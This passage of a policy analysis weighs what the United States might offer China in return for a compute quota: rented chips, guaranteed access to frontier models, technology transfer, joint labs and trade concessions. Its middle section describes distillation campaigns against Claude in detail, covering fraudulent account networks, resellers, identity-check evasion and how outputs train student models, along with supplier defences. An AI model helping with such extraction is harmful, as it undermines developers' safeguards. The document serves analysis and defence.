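The value of this relief depends on how much of its quota China can fill with its own chips. Rhodium's strict path gives a rough idea of where China might stand in 2030 without relief. If Chinese production is weak, the gap is 17 to 1, so against 10 million American chips China would have about 590,000 and could rent another 1.4 million within a quota of 2 million. If production is strong, the gap is 5 to 1, and Chinese factories would already have filled the quota, leaving no room for rented chips.

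Chinese leaders have told their companies to buy from Huawei even when a better chip was available in Hong Kong. They would find it hard to accept a smaller quota in return for rented compute that they would need only if Huawei failed. They might still accept the trade for the next two or three years, while Chinese factories cannot make enough chips, but a quota that lasted longer would need another inducement after that.

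## Guaranteed access to frontier models and the risk of copying

The United States could offer China the use of American models instead of the chips to build its own. Chinese companies and scientists would send requests to a model such as Anthropic's Claude and receive answers, while the developer kept the *weights*, the model's trained parameters. Washington does not appear to have offered this. It would cost the American government little if Chinese customers paid for what they used. The risk is that Chinese developers would distil the models, using their answers to train Chinese ones, which would give China more capability of its own as well as the use of American models.

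### What a guarantee would contain

"Access" is too vague a word for a treaty. Negotiators would have to settle at least these terms:

- a volume of use, probably in tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write)
- a maximum delay between a model's release in the United States and its release to Chinese users
- a price
- privacy, meaning who outside China may read the requests, and for what purpose
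- continuity, meaning how much notice China gets before an interruption and what it receives if the supply stops

The maximum delay depends on what counts as a release. Anthropic, for example, does not offer its Mythos 5 model to the general public, so a promise of "the newest public model" would not cover it.

The price matters because China already has a grey market in American AI. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes resellers who get around identity checks and charge Chinese users as much as 70% to 90% less than the official price. At list price, a lawful service would cost those users three to ten times what they pay now. It would be more reliable, though, because some resellers secretly substitute weaker models. Some also sell their customers' requests and the models' answers to Chinese AI developers.

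### Using AI and building it

A hospital with access to a frontier model can use it to read scans, and a software company can use it to write code, but neither learns how to make the next model, which takes chips, data and experienced engineers. Access therefore looks attractive to the state offering it, because it could give China much of the economic benefit of AI while adding little to China's ability to compete. But access is incomplete compensation, because it doesn't restore the ability to build AI that a country partly loses when it gives up chips. If the agreement collapsed, China would also lose the American models and have fewer chips with which to replace them.

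In practice, use and development overlap. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Alibaba used Claude to help build its internal systems for developing models and to advance its research on model architecture, and SenseTime used it to launch and monitor training runs. A model that writes good code will also write it for AI research. The treaty could prohibit that use, but the supplier would have to read customers' code to enforce the ban.

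### How distillation works

Distillation has three steps:

1. A developer collects a large number of prompts, such as programming tasks or mathematics problems.
2. It sends them to the stronger model (the teacher), saves the outputs and discards the bad ones.
3. It trains its own model (the student) to produce the same outputs, adjusting the student's parameters a little after each batch.

The teacher can also grade the student's own attempts, and the developer can then train the student towards those with high grades. Companies ordinarily use these methods on their own models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) acknowledges that AI companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions for customers. The dispute is over distilling someone else's model without permission.

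How much a student learns from an output depends on what the output contains. The answer to a mathematics problem may be a single number, which barely helps the student with the next problem. A *reasoning trace*, the text a model writes while working towards its answer, also contains the intermediate steps, false starts and corrections. An *agent record* shows the steps a model takes during a long task on a computer, such as opening a file, running a test, reading the error message and trying something else. Such records are expensive to make from scratch because the developer needs a working software environment and a model good enough to finish the task.

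Older research gives some idea of how training on a model's answers differs from training on its reasoning traces. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained small open models on answers from ChatGPT. The models picked up ChatGPT's confident style and at first impressed human raters, but targeted tests found little improvement on tasks that the training data did not cover well. In *s1* (2025), Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues trained an open 32-billion-parameter model on 1,000 problems, picked from 59,000, with reasoning traces from a Google model. They report that its score on a hard mathematics competition rose from 27% to 50%, compared with 60% for the Google model. The models trained in these studies also differed in size and quality, so the traces do not explain all of the difference in results.

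### The accusations of 2026

OpenAI told a House committee in February 2026 that DeepSeek was making "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American models, according to a memo seen by Bloomberg and reported by Taipei Times (2026). OpenAI also said that users of accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had developed ways around its access restrictions, and that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs for distillation (memo quoted in The News International).

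Anthropic has published far more detailed numbers. In February it reported over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Its September report named seven Chinese developers and gave counts for five:

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
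| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | over 3,500 at the peak |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 5,380 in one network |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | no figure |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 273 over ten days |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | over 1,500 |

The other two, SenseTime and MiniMax, got at least some of their material through resellers. SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude, and MiniMax set up its own reselling business behind a shell company.

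Public accusation did not deter Alibaba. In a June letter, reported by Reuters and carried in AsiaOne's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026), Anthropic called the company's campaign the largest it knew of. According to Uren, Anthropic counted 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. If the September total for May to July used the same method, at least 122 million exchanges came after 5 June, or about 2.2 million a day. Anthropic may also have later traced more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba.

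On 8 September three American security agencies accused six companies of extracting billions of tokens since 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge (Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026)). The next day, a spokesperson for China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones (Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026)). The ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington used distillation as a pretext for action against Chinese firms. It had said in July that many American companies distil Chinese models.

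The companies have said little. DeepSeek did not immediately answer Reuters about the OpenAI memo. Alibaba had not replied to the state newspaper Global Times by the time of Chen and Zhang's (2026) report on the June letter, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. They quote Tian Feng, the former head of a research institute at SenseTime, as saying that Anthropic wants to "kick away the ladder".

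Chen and Li object that the American advisory gave no evidence. That objection applies less to Anthropic's report, which gives dates, volumes and targets, although only Anthropic has the logs and it has a commercial interest. But OpenAI and Google have described the same practice, and Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who studies US–China competition, told the Senate that there is strong evidence of it (Toner 2026). The accusations probably have some basis.

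The counts are a poor guide to how much the Chinese models learned, though. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some customers' requests to Claude and returned its answers as their own, so part of the traffic served customers directly. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up text it had already collected. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that none of the disclosures measures how much distillation has contributed to China's AI sector as a whole.

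### How much a copy gains, and what it costs

DeepSeek's 2025 paper on its R1 model compares two ways of training a 32-billion-parameter open model. The model scored 73% on the same mathematics competition after training on about 800,000 outputs that DeepSeek had prepared with R1, which scored 80%. It reached only 47% when DeepSeek instead used large-scale trial-and-error training. Distillation therefore closed most of the gap to R1, in a subject where answers are easy to check.

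Anthropic's September report says that its own research found significant gains in coding, reasoning and agentic work from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. A distilled model could also help with dangerous biological or cyber tasks even if the exchanges hardly touched on them. Anthropic gives no scores or compute costs. But an April memo from Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, says that foreign developers can't replicate the full capabilities of the American originals, though they can sell something similar for less (Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026)).

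The training itself can be very cheap. Muennighoff and colleagues needed 16 H100s for 26 minutes, which would cost about $19 at the October rental price. For larger collections, a common rule of thumb puts the compute at six operations per parameter per token:

$$\text{FLOP} \approx 6 \times \text{parameters} \times \text{tokens}.$$

The table applies this to a student model with 32 billion parameters. Anthropic attributes the 151 million exchanges to Alibaba, but their lengths are guesses.

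| Outputs used for training | Tokens | FLOP | Status in the Scher draft treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small collection | 10 billion | $1.9\times10^{21}$ | free |
| 151 million exchanges of 2,000 tokens | 300 billion | $5.8\times10^{22}$ | needs approval |
| 151 million exchanges of 50,000 tokens | 7.6 trillion | $1.4\times10^{24}$ | prohibited |

The middle run would take 1,000 H100s less than two days. Anthropic argued in February that export controls limit distillation at scale because it requires advanced chips. That is true of the largest collections of examples and of long trial-and-error training, but a developer that chooses its examples well can stay far below any plausible cap. Distillation does not replace the expensive first stage of training, because the student model must already be capable, but Chinese developers have plenty of capable models.

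A limit on the volume of access would not help much either. One Tencent model handled 14.7 trillion tokens in a week in September through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. If each exchange used 2,000 tokens, Alibaba's three-month campaign would come to 2% of that week's total. Any allowance large enough to matter to the Chinese economy would have room for several such campaigns.

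### Defences and privacy

Suppliers defend themselves by looking for usage unlike that of ordinary customers, tracing accounts to the organisation behind them, checking identities and showing customers only a summary of the model's reasoning. These measures have had some effect. Zhipu gave up on Anthropic's Fable model after the model's safeguards spoiled the results, and turned to models it considered less well protected. But when Anthropic banned one large group of Alibaba's accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another group.

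Under a guarantee, the supplier would have the names and addresses of lawful customers, so it would know whom to hold responsible for copying. But it could no longer simply ban customers who copy, because China would call that a breach of the treaty. A workable rule might deduct proven copying from the next quarter's allowance, with a panel to decide disputed cases.

The harder conflict is over privacy. To catch copying, the supplier has to look at what customers send. According to Anthropic's report, the requests that Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded included surveillance footage that a user with probable links to the Chinese military was analysing, live passwords for a Russian government database, and details of a case management system for a Chinese police bureau. Anthropic made these findings public and says it shares intelligence with authorities where appropriate. Chinese security officials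 could reasonably conclude that guaranteed access would give the United States a steady source of intelligence. If they insisted on full privacy, the supplier would lose its best means of detecting distillation.

In return for lawful access to American models, Beijing could forbid its companies to distil them and so take over part of the policing. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, reportedly adopted such a rule for its own researchers in 2023 and accepted slower progress as a result (Stan, 2026, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*). So a large Chinese developer can operate under the restriction. But Beijing would have to outlaw a practice that its commerce ministry calls normal, and American officials would have to believe it was enforcing the law.

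### Would the supply continue?

Two decisions from the past fifteen months, one by a company and one by the American government, would worry a Chinese negotiator.

Anthropic did not sell Claude in China, but Chinese firms could use it through subsidiaries abroad. In September 2025 it barred any company more than 50% owned by entities in unsupported regions, wherever that company operated. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) argues that Chinese law can force such firms to share data and help the intelligence services, and that they might distil its models. OpenAI's products are also unavailable in China, and RTÉ notes that their absence spurred the growth of Chinese models. A president who promised access would be promising what private companies own and have chosen not to sell. The government would have to compel them by law, or buy the service and pass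 it on, which would again depend on getting money from Congress.

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both off for every customer (Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, 2026), presumably because it couldn't sort its users by nationality on short notice. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments (The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*). Fable 5 was available again the next day.

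The interruption lasted less than three weeks, or about 5% of a year, but a bank or a hospital loses more than 5% of the value of access because it has to keep another system ready for the next order. The controls also applied to customers in allied countries. If Washington will cut off British and Japanese companies without notice, a Chinese company should expect at least the same. The probability of delivery in the acceptance condition must therefore be low for an offer of this kind, unless China receives something that an American order can't cut off.

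### Three ways to supply the models

Access could take several forms, which differ in how much they give and how much they leak.

| Arrangement | What China gains | What could leak | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open programming access | Products and services across the economy | Outputs in bulk | The supplier or Washington, at once |
| Supervised use at monitored sites | Help with chosen research problems | Little, if outputs stay on site | The supplier or Washington, at once |
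| A copy held by a third party | Lasting use of one model | The whole model, if someone steals it | The host |

Open programming access lets a customer's software send requests straight to the model. China would gain by far the most from this kind of access, which the distillation campaigns also used.

Under supervised use, approved scientists would use the models at sites where an inspectorate records the work and releases only finished results, such as a list of candidate drugs. Anthropic's September report argues for something similar in biology, though out of concern about weapons. It concludes that developers can offer frontier biological capabilities safely only to trusted users, with checks on the user's institution and some retention of data. Limiting the number of users would do little to prevent copying, so the inspectors would have to control what leaves the site. Ten thousand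 scientists making 100 requests a day would generate 30 million exchanges in a month, more than Anthropic attributes to Moonshot over three months. Supervision would also exclude nearly all commercial use and require Chinese scientists to show foreigners what they were working on.

A third party in a country that both governments trusted could hold a copy of the weights and run the model for Chinese users. Alternatively, it could keep the copy sealed and run it only if the United States stopped supplying access. Neither an American company nor a later president could then end the service alone, and the host could keep users' requests private from the US government. The danger is that someone could steal the weights. The thief would have the complete model, ready to run, and could train away its safeguards, whereas distillation takes some effort and transfers only part of a model's ability.

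That danger would be smaller if the copy were of an older model. If Chinese developers had already matched the model, a leak would do the United States almost no harm, but China would also gain almost nothing from having it, except insurance against losing access to newer models provided through another channel. A sealed older model might be a sensible addition to supervised use, since it would keep the work going if the United States withdrew, but it seems unlikely to persuade anyone to give up chips.

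### What access is worth when Chinese models are close behind

Chinese companies publish many of their best models as open weights, which users can run privately and nobody can withdraw. Guaranteed access to American models has to be better than what these open models offer. If the best Chinese model is eight months behind the American frontier, as McGuire estimates, access with no delay puts Chinese users eight months ahead of what they have at home. A six-month delay reduces that gain to two months, and a nine-month delay eliminates it.

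Many users evidently find the Chinese models good enough. Chen and Li report that by early September, Chinese models had led American ones in weekly use on OpenRouter for 19 weeks in a row. That lead reflects price more than ability, and the figures exclude everyone who buys directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. Still, it suggests that an American model would add little for much everyday work. Access would matter most for the hardest tasks, which are also the ones where the United States would most want to withhold it.

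If distillation really ended, access to frontier models would become more valuable, because Chinese models would probably fall further behind. But China would also become more dependent on the supplier, which Beijing would hardly welcome.

The value of access also depends on what the treaty caps. If it limited only chips, American developers could keep training better models than China could, and access would become more valuable every year. If it froze the size of training runs, neither side could train a much larger model, and the most valuable models might be those American companies had finished before the freeze. The Scher draft would let existing models stay in use. China would then want access to models that nobody was allowed to rebuild, and by distilling them it could recover some of the ability the treaty was meant to put out of reach.

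Guaranteed access may be worth more for the computing power it provides than for the models themselves. Each request runs on hardware in the supplier's data centre, so a country with a small quota would get the use of chips it doesn't own. If Chinese requests used 500,000 H100-equivalents, that would add a quarter to a quota of 2 million. As with rented compute, negotiators would have to decide whose quota those chips count against.

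Beijing might still turn down broad access. It kept most H200s out of the mainland, where they would have competed with Huawei's chips, and American models would likewise compete with those of Alibaba and DeepSeek. Censorship is another obstacle. Anthropic reported in February that DeepSeek had Claude write censorship-safe versions of answers about dissidents and party leaders, so Beijing would probably not let an uncensored American chatbot serve the Chinese public. An offer limited to medicine, materials and other sciences would avoid most of these objections, but it would compensate China for only a small part of what it gave up.

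## Technology transfer and joint research

Technology transfer gives the recipient the ability to make something, whereas a sale provides only the product. A factory that learns how to make a chip, for example, can keep producing it for years. Similarly, sharing the methods used to train an AI model is technology transfer, but giving access to the finished model is not. Because a state cannot take back know-how once it has shared it, technology transfer appeals most to recipients that distrust the state providing it, and it worries that state more than other forms of compensation do.

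*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) describes three things that a leading AI state could share: the resources for developing AI (compute, skilled people, data and information about training methods), access to finished systems, and a portion of the profits. It also finds three motives for sharing: some people want faster growth in poorer countries, some want those countries to control their own technology, and some governments want diplomatic gains, such as wider acceptance of safety rules. The motive for a compute deal with China would be mostly diplomatic.

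Their list of problems is longer. Sharing may be unnecessary if markets spread the benefits anyway, or hard to achieve because companies and governments have to bear the cost. It may also spread dangerous capabilities, conflict with the leading states' strategic aims, or let the donor coerce recipients.

If rivals credibly promise to share the benefits of AI, losing the race can do less harm, so a state that is behind has less reason to take risks. But Dennis and colleagues warn that sharing specific AI technologies could narrow the gap between rivals and tempt a state into a race it would otherwise have avoided. They also point out that one resource is of little use without the others, since training methods don't help a country that has no chips or engineers. China has plenty of engineers and a growing chip industry, so it could use almost anything it received.

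### Civilian nuclear aid and the bomb

The Non-Proliferation Treaty is the main precedent for offering technology in return for restraint. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, and in return Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits all parties to "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment and materials for it, according to the UN disarmament office's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*. The American reading, set out in New Paradigms Forum's *NPT Article IV*, is that a state has a right to these benefits only if it meets its non-proliferation obligations. Article I also forbids the nuclear powers to help anyone else build a bomb, so suppliers have to share nuclear technology without enabling its most dangerous use.

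Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, argues that civilian nuclear agreements failed to keep civilian and military uses apart. In data on more than 2,000 of these agreements from 1950 to 2000, countries that received aid were more likely to start weapons programmes and to succeed in building weapons, especially if they faced security threats. This was true even of seemingly innocuous aid, such as training scientists.

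Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, asks the narrower question of whether countries with nuclear power plants go on to seek weapons. Twenty-eight countries had nuclear energy programmes and never sought weapons.

| | With nuclear energy | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of starting a weapons programme (reactor operating) | 0.17% | 0.25% |
| The same, also counting reactors under construction | 0.51% | 0.20% |
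| Weapons programmes that produced a bomb | 4 of 9 | 3 of 8 |

In the second row, countries with reactors seek weapons more often, but much of the difference disappears once Miller accounts for their being richer and more industrial. The remaining 40% increase in the odds of seeking weapons is statistically indistinguishable from no effect. However, these events are so rare that a moderate effect could easily go undetected. The 0.17% in the first row represents a single country, Argentina.

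The two studies are compatible. Fuhrmann counts agreements of many kinds, and more than twenty countries in that dataset signed agreements on nuclear power but never started building a power reactor. These countries may have gained knowledge without the restraints that Miller thinks come with a working energy programme. Reactors attract inspectors and foreign intelligence agencies, and most need imported fuel, which suppliers can cut off. Governments that already wanted a bomb may also have sought aid, in which case aid caused less of the spread than Fuhrmann's correlation suggests.

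Suppliers were much stricter about enrichment and reprocessing, the steps that produce material for bombs. In the 1970s the United States opposed planned exports of this technology to Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan. According to Miller, in every case it at least partly blocked the exports or tightened the safeguards. For compute, the closest counterpart to enrichment is the ability to make advanced chips.

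### Which transfers undo the cap

The table ranks the main candidates by erosion, starting with the worst. The ranking is a judgement, since nobody has measured these effects.

| Transfer | How it could raise China's AI capability |
|---|---|
| Chipmaking equipment and process knowledge | More chips every year, including after the agreement ends |
| Training methods | More capability from each permitted chip |
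| Safety research | Little from tests, possibly a lot from new training techniques |
| Applications in medicine or energy | Mostly indirect, through wealth and cheaper electricity |
| Verification tools | Almost none, and they make cheating harder |

Training methods come second because they let a state get more from its quota. If a new method halves the compute needed for a given result, two million chips can achieve what previously took four million. American companies also guard these methods as their core intellectual property, so a president could not simply promise to share them.

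Medical applications are safer, though a system that designs drugs might also help someone design a pathogen. In energy, the United States may have little to offer, since Chinese companies already dominate solar panel and battery production.

Verification tools, such as devices that prove what a chip has been doing, are an unusual form of compensation because the state that provides them also benefits from their use. China would be very unlikely to accept a sealed American device in its data centres, so engineers from both countries would probably have to design it together. Chinese engineers would then also learn what the device can't detect.

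### Why chipmaking equipment is the hardest case

Suppose China has a quota of two million chips and each lasts five years. Its factories can already make the 400,000 a year needed to replace the ones that wear out. The United States and its allies then supply equipment that can make another million a year.

China has no lawful use at home for the extra output while the agreement holds, but if the agreement ends, its stock of chips grows by a million a year and doubles in two years. Selling China a million finished chips would have added to that stock only once, and the chips would have worn out in five years. Rhodium Group projects that under strict American controls, China would have more than three times as much compute in 2030 if its factories do well as if they do badly.

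The machines need spare parts and servicing from their makers, so the suppliers would keep some leverage. But Chinese engineers would learn from operating the machines and could use that knowledge to build their own.

Equipment transfers would also weaken verification. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) notes that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, while each controlled nuclear dual-use good has 6 to 59 manufacturers. A cap on chips is enforceable in large part because of this concentration, and helping China build a second supply chain would reduce that concentration. Belfield's version of a non-proliferation treaty for AI rewards compliant states with imports of advanced chips, which leaves production where it is.

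Still, there is a reasonable case for supplying China with chipmaking equipment. China is building chip factories anyway, and foreign equipment could come with inspectors who count everything that leaves the plant. Miller's restraints might then apply, because China would risk losing its supply of parts if it cheated. This would work best if all of China's advanced chips came from inspected plants. If China also had a secret factory, engineers could apply what they learned in the inspected plants to the secret one.

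The United States could not deliver the equipment alone either. The most advanced lithography machines are made in the Netherlands, and both the Netherlands and Japan help enforce the current export controls, so both would have to agree.

### Joint laboratories

Joint research is an alternative to handing over technology. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews several proposals for an international laboratory that would be the only one allowed to develop the most powerful models. One proposal is for a Joint AI Safety Laboratory, which would train models above $10^{23}$ FLOP and study how to make AI do what people intend. Training above $2.5\times10^{25}$ FLOP would be prohibited everywhere, including in the laboratory.

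Such a laboratory could offer China something close to equality at the frontier even if its national quota were small. But the laboratory would also transfer training methods, which its scientists would take home with them. A laboratory that studied only safety would spread less of this knowledge.

### Gan's model of how long a pause can last

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, November 2026) gives a rare numerical estimate of what joint safety work could add to an agreement. It models a leader and a follower that both stop improving their AI while their compute keeps growing. The later a country secretly resumes development, the more compute it has and the faster it can move. A follower that cheats at the start of the pause needs 12 months to catch the leader, while one that cheats after two years needs only 5.7 months.

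Monitoring has to catch the cheater within that time. In Gan's example, cooperation is worth 2.5 to each country, a race is worth 1.0, and cheating without being caught in time is worth 3.2. If inspectors find a violation at a rate of $m$ per month and there are $w$ months in which to catch it, the chance of missing it is $e^{-mw}$. Cheating doesn't pay if

$$2.5 \ge 3.2\,e^{-mw} + 1.0\,(1-e^{-mw}),$$

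which requires $mw \ge 0.383$. A shorter window therefore needs more monitoring. But each country gains only 1.5 from cooperating, and monitoring costs it $27m$, so it will pay for at most $1.5/27 \approx 0.056$ findings a month. The window must then be at least

$$\frac{0.383}{0.056} \approx 6.9\ \text{months}.$$

The follower's catch-up time drops below this threshold after month 18.9. From then on, the monitoring needed to deter cheating would cost more than cooperation is worth.

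If the agreement also commits the follower to do as much safety research as the leader, and inspectors can verify it, the risk of catastrophe during a three-year pause falls by about a third in Gan's simulation. Cooperation becomes worth 2.6, cheating becomes less tempting, and a window of 5.4 months is enough. The agreement then lasts until month 25.5.

Other assumptions change the date just as much:

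| Change to Gan's example | Last month in which the agreement holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Verified matching safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | never |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| The leader's cheating also gets faster as compute grows | 12.4 |
| The follower's own research runs at 0.42 of the leader's pace, up from 0.13 | 2.5 |

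Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs for illustration and assumes that inspectors never raise a false alarm, so 18.9 months is not a forecast of how long a real treaty would last. The 6.6 months gained from safety research indicate the direction of the effect more reliably than its size.

The last row matters most for China. In the model, research speed rises with the square root of compute, so the follower in the basic example does research only as fast as a country with 1.7% of the leader's compute. China has about 10% of American compute, which would put its own research at roughly 0.32 of the American pace. Gan's variants on either side of 0.32 last 8.0 and 2.5 months.

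A compute quota would change this, because Gan's window shrinks only while compute grows. If both countries' stocks stayed fixed, the window would stay at its starting length of between 7.6 and 9.1 months in those two variants, which is just long enough. Chipmaking equipment would bring the problem back, because a country with spare factories could start expanding its stock as soon as it decided to cheat.

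### Can safety research stay separate from capability?

Gan assumes that safety research adds nothing to capability, which is doubtful. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards answers people prefer, came partly from researchers who wanted AI to follow human intentions, and it then helped turn language models into useful commercial chatbots. A method that makes AI agents more reliable could also improve both safety and capability. If shared safety work raised the follower's research pace from 0.13 to 0.27 of the leader's, Gan's agreement would last only about 8 months, so the harm would outweigh the benefit.

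Some safety work is much easier to share. Tests for dangerous capabilities, reports of accidents and methods for containing a misbehaving model reveal little about how to build a better one, although some tests show where a model is weak, which helps developers improve it. There is a precedent in space. Dennis and colleagues note that the United States gives other governments, including China's, tracking data to prevent satellite collisions. A sensible rule would be to share methods for testing and containing models, but review new training techniques case by case.

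Giving away safety research could benefit the United States even without a quota. Gan also considers a scenario in which the leader pauses alone for a year, after which both countries develop very advanced AI. The risk of catastrophe is 94% if the follower continues its own weaker safety programme, but 47% if it also adopts half of the leader's safety progress. Both risks are high because the scenario is very pessimistic, but the size of the drop suggests that the leader could gain from sharing its research.

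Safety research is a weak bargaining chip. If Beijing knows that Washington wants China to have the research anyway, it has no reason to accept a smaller quota in return. Sharing the research can still help a deal by making both countries safer under the cap.

### Safe gifts and wanted gifts

China's conduct so far suggests that it wants the risky transfers most. Its diplomats used the 2024 safety talks to complain about export controls, and its government has since turned down good chips so that its own chip factories can grow. It would probably value better factories very highly.

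In the invented numbers used earlier, China needs at least 10 units of compensation to accept the small quota. If safety research, verification tools and medical applications were together worth 5 to China, the offer would fail even if China were certain to receive them all. Equipment might be worth 20, but it could let China outgrow the cap within a few years.

Some technologies that are relatively safe to share are also wanted. Chinese hospitals and drug companies could gain a lot from American medical AI, and erosion would be modest. Older machinery for making car and appliance chips would also do less damage than advanced machinery, but China already has much of it.

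## Trade concessions and security assurances

Tariff cuts would raise Chinese exporters' profits, and promises of military restraint might reassure Chinese generals. Neither would weaken the quota much, because neither brings chips, models or know-how into China, and exporters can't use their profits to buy extra compute as long as inspectors enforce the quota. The harder problem is whether Beijing could count on either kind of promise for as long as the quota lasted.

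### Tariffs and rare earths since 2025

American tariffs on Chinese goods reached 145% in April 2025. China raised its own tariffs and began requiring licences to export rare earths, metals used in magnets for cars, aircraft and missiles. The experts in ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans*, a discussion from September 2025, differed on how strong this made China. One argued that Beijing had won a series of concessions by convincing Washington, falsely, that it had all the leverage. Another thought the Trump administration was already reluctant to expand its chip controls for fear of losing rare earths.

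Trump and Xi agreed on a one-year truce in South Korea on 30 October 2025. The United States cut its tariffs by ten percentage points and kept another tariff at 10% until 10 November 2026, according to EY's *US President announces new trade and economic deal with China* (2025). China suspended some tariffs on American farm goods and promised to buy soybeans. It also suspended rare earth controls, according to China Briefing's *The Xi-Trump Summit* (2026).

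At their Beijing summit in May 2026, the two leaders created a Board of Trade to negotiate tariff cuts on "non-sensitive" goods. China promised to buy $17 billion of American farm products a year until 2028, in addition to soybeans. That is about twice what American farmers sold to China in 2025 (Geo News, *China to buy at least $17bn in US agricultural products annually*, 2026). China also said it would address American shortages of yttrium, scandium, neodymium and indium (Trivium China, 2026). In September the White House was still working to return rare earth shipments to "appropriate levels" (Fortune, *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026), so China's delivery has been incomplete too.

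The September summit extended the truce by two months, to 10 January 2027, and each government listed about $30 billion of the other's goods for lower tariffs. AsiaOne's *China, US agree tariff cuts on $76b of goods* (2026), whose headline figure is in Singapore dollars, reports that China would lower tariffs on American corn, wheat, meat and medical devices, and the United States would lower them on Chinese coffee makers, toys and Christmas tree lamps. On 9 November China kept an additional 24% tariff on American goods suspended until the same date and left a 10% tariff in place (Yicai Global's *[CIIE] China Extends Trade Truce With US by Two Months* (2026)).

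Six days after the Shenzhen meeting, the US trade representative proposed new tariffs on 14 economies. Most Chinese goods would face tariffs of up to 20% and some up to 10%, while goods on the Board of Trade list would be exempt, according to Newsroom America's *USTR Proposes Section 301 Capacity Tariffs on 14 Economies* (2026). China's commerce ministry condemned the proposal but noted the exemption, and asked Washington to implement the $30 billion arrangement soon (Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. additional tariffs on China, other economies* (2026)).

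So far Beijing has obtained tariff relief by buying soybeans and other farm goods and making concessions on rare earths. If Washington wanted Beijing to accept a compute quota in return for the same relief, it would have to give up some of those benefits or offer deeper tariff cuts. It would also have to combine two negotiations that it has kept apart, since the Board of Trade handles only goods that neither side considers strategic.

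### Who can grant tariff relief, and who can take it back

The American Constitution gives Congress the power to set tariffs. Presidents use it only through laws in which Congress has delegated part of it, as Congressional Research Service's *Congressional and Presidential Authority to Impose Import Tariffs* (2026) explains. The law that matters most here is Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets the trade representative respond to foreign practices that burden American commerce:

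- It sets no maximum rate.
- The tariffs lapse after four years, unless an American industry that benefits from them asks for more time.
- The trade representative can change or end them if they are "no longer appropriate", after consulting interested parties and reporting to Congress.

A president could therefore grant China tariff relief without a vote in Congress. But a federal appeals court ruled in 2025 that the "no longer appropriate" clause also allows tariff increases, and in June 2026 the Supreme Court let that ruling stand, according to Legis1. A later trade representative could use the same clause to raise the tariffs again.

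Section 301 tariffs have also been hard to remove. The first Trump administration imposed them on China in 2018, and the Biden administration kept them in 2022 and raised the rate on electric cars to 100% in 2024. Every four years, industries that benefit from a tariff can ask to keep it, but Chinese exporters have no comparable right.

Courts can also change the terms of a trade deal. On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court held that the emergency-powers law behind many of the 2025 tariffs does not authorise tariffs (Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs* (2026)). China had made concessions the previous October partly to reduce tariffs that the court then struck down without China giving anything in return. The administration began replacing them under other laws, including new Section 301 tariffs in July, which Beijing condemned without retaliating (Xu (2026),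 in *China condemns US over new Section 301 tariffs*). By late November, federal courts had cut back the tariff programme twice in a year (Almazora (2026), in *New Section 301 tariffs target China, EU and 12 other trade partners*).

Washington seems to be rebuilding the agreed level of protection more than escaping from it. Newsroom America notes that the proposed 20% ceiling matches the rate in the October 2025 arrangement, and the draft leaves out the goods that the two sides had picked for cuts. A Chinese negotiator could still see an attempt to escape the agreement, because the United States has repeatedly replaced the legal basis of its tariffs and proposed a new round within a week of a friendly summit. That reading fits the facts less well, but the record covers only 13 months, under one president.

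A quota might last ten years, which would include at least two presidential elections. In the earlier invented example, China accepted the package only if it put the chance of full delivery at two thirds or more. For relief to have that chance of surviving ten years, the risk of losing it in any one year can be no higher than

$$1-\left(\tfrac23\right)^{1/10}\approx 4\%.$$

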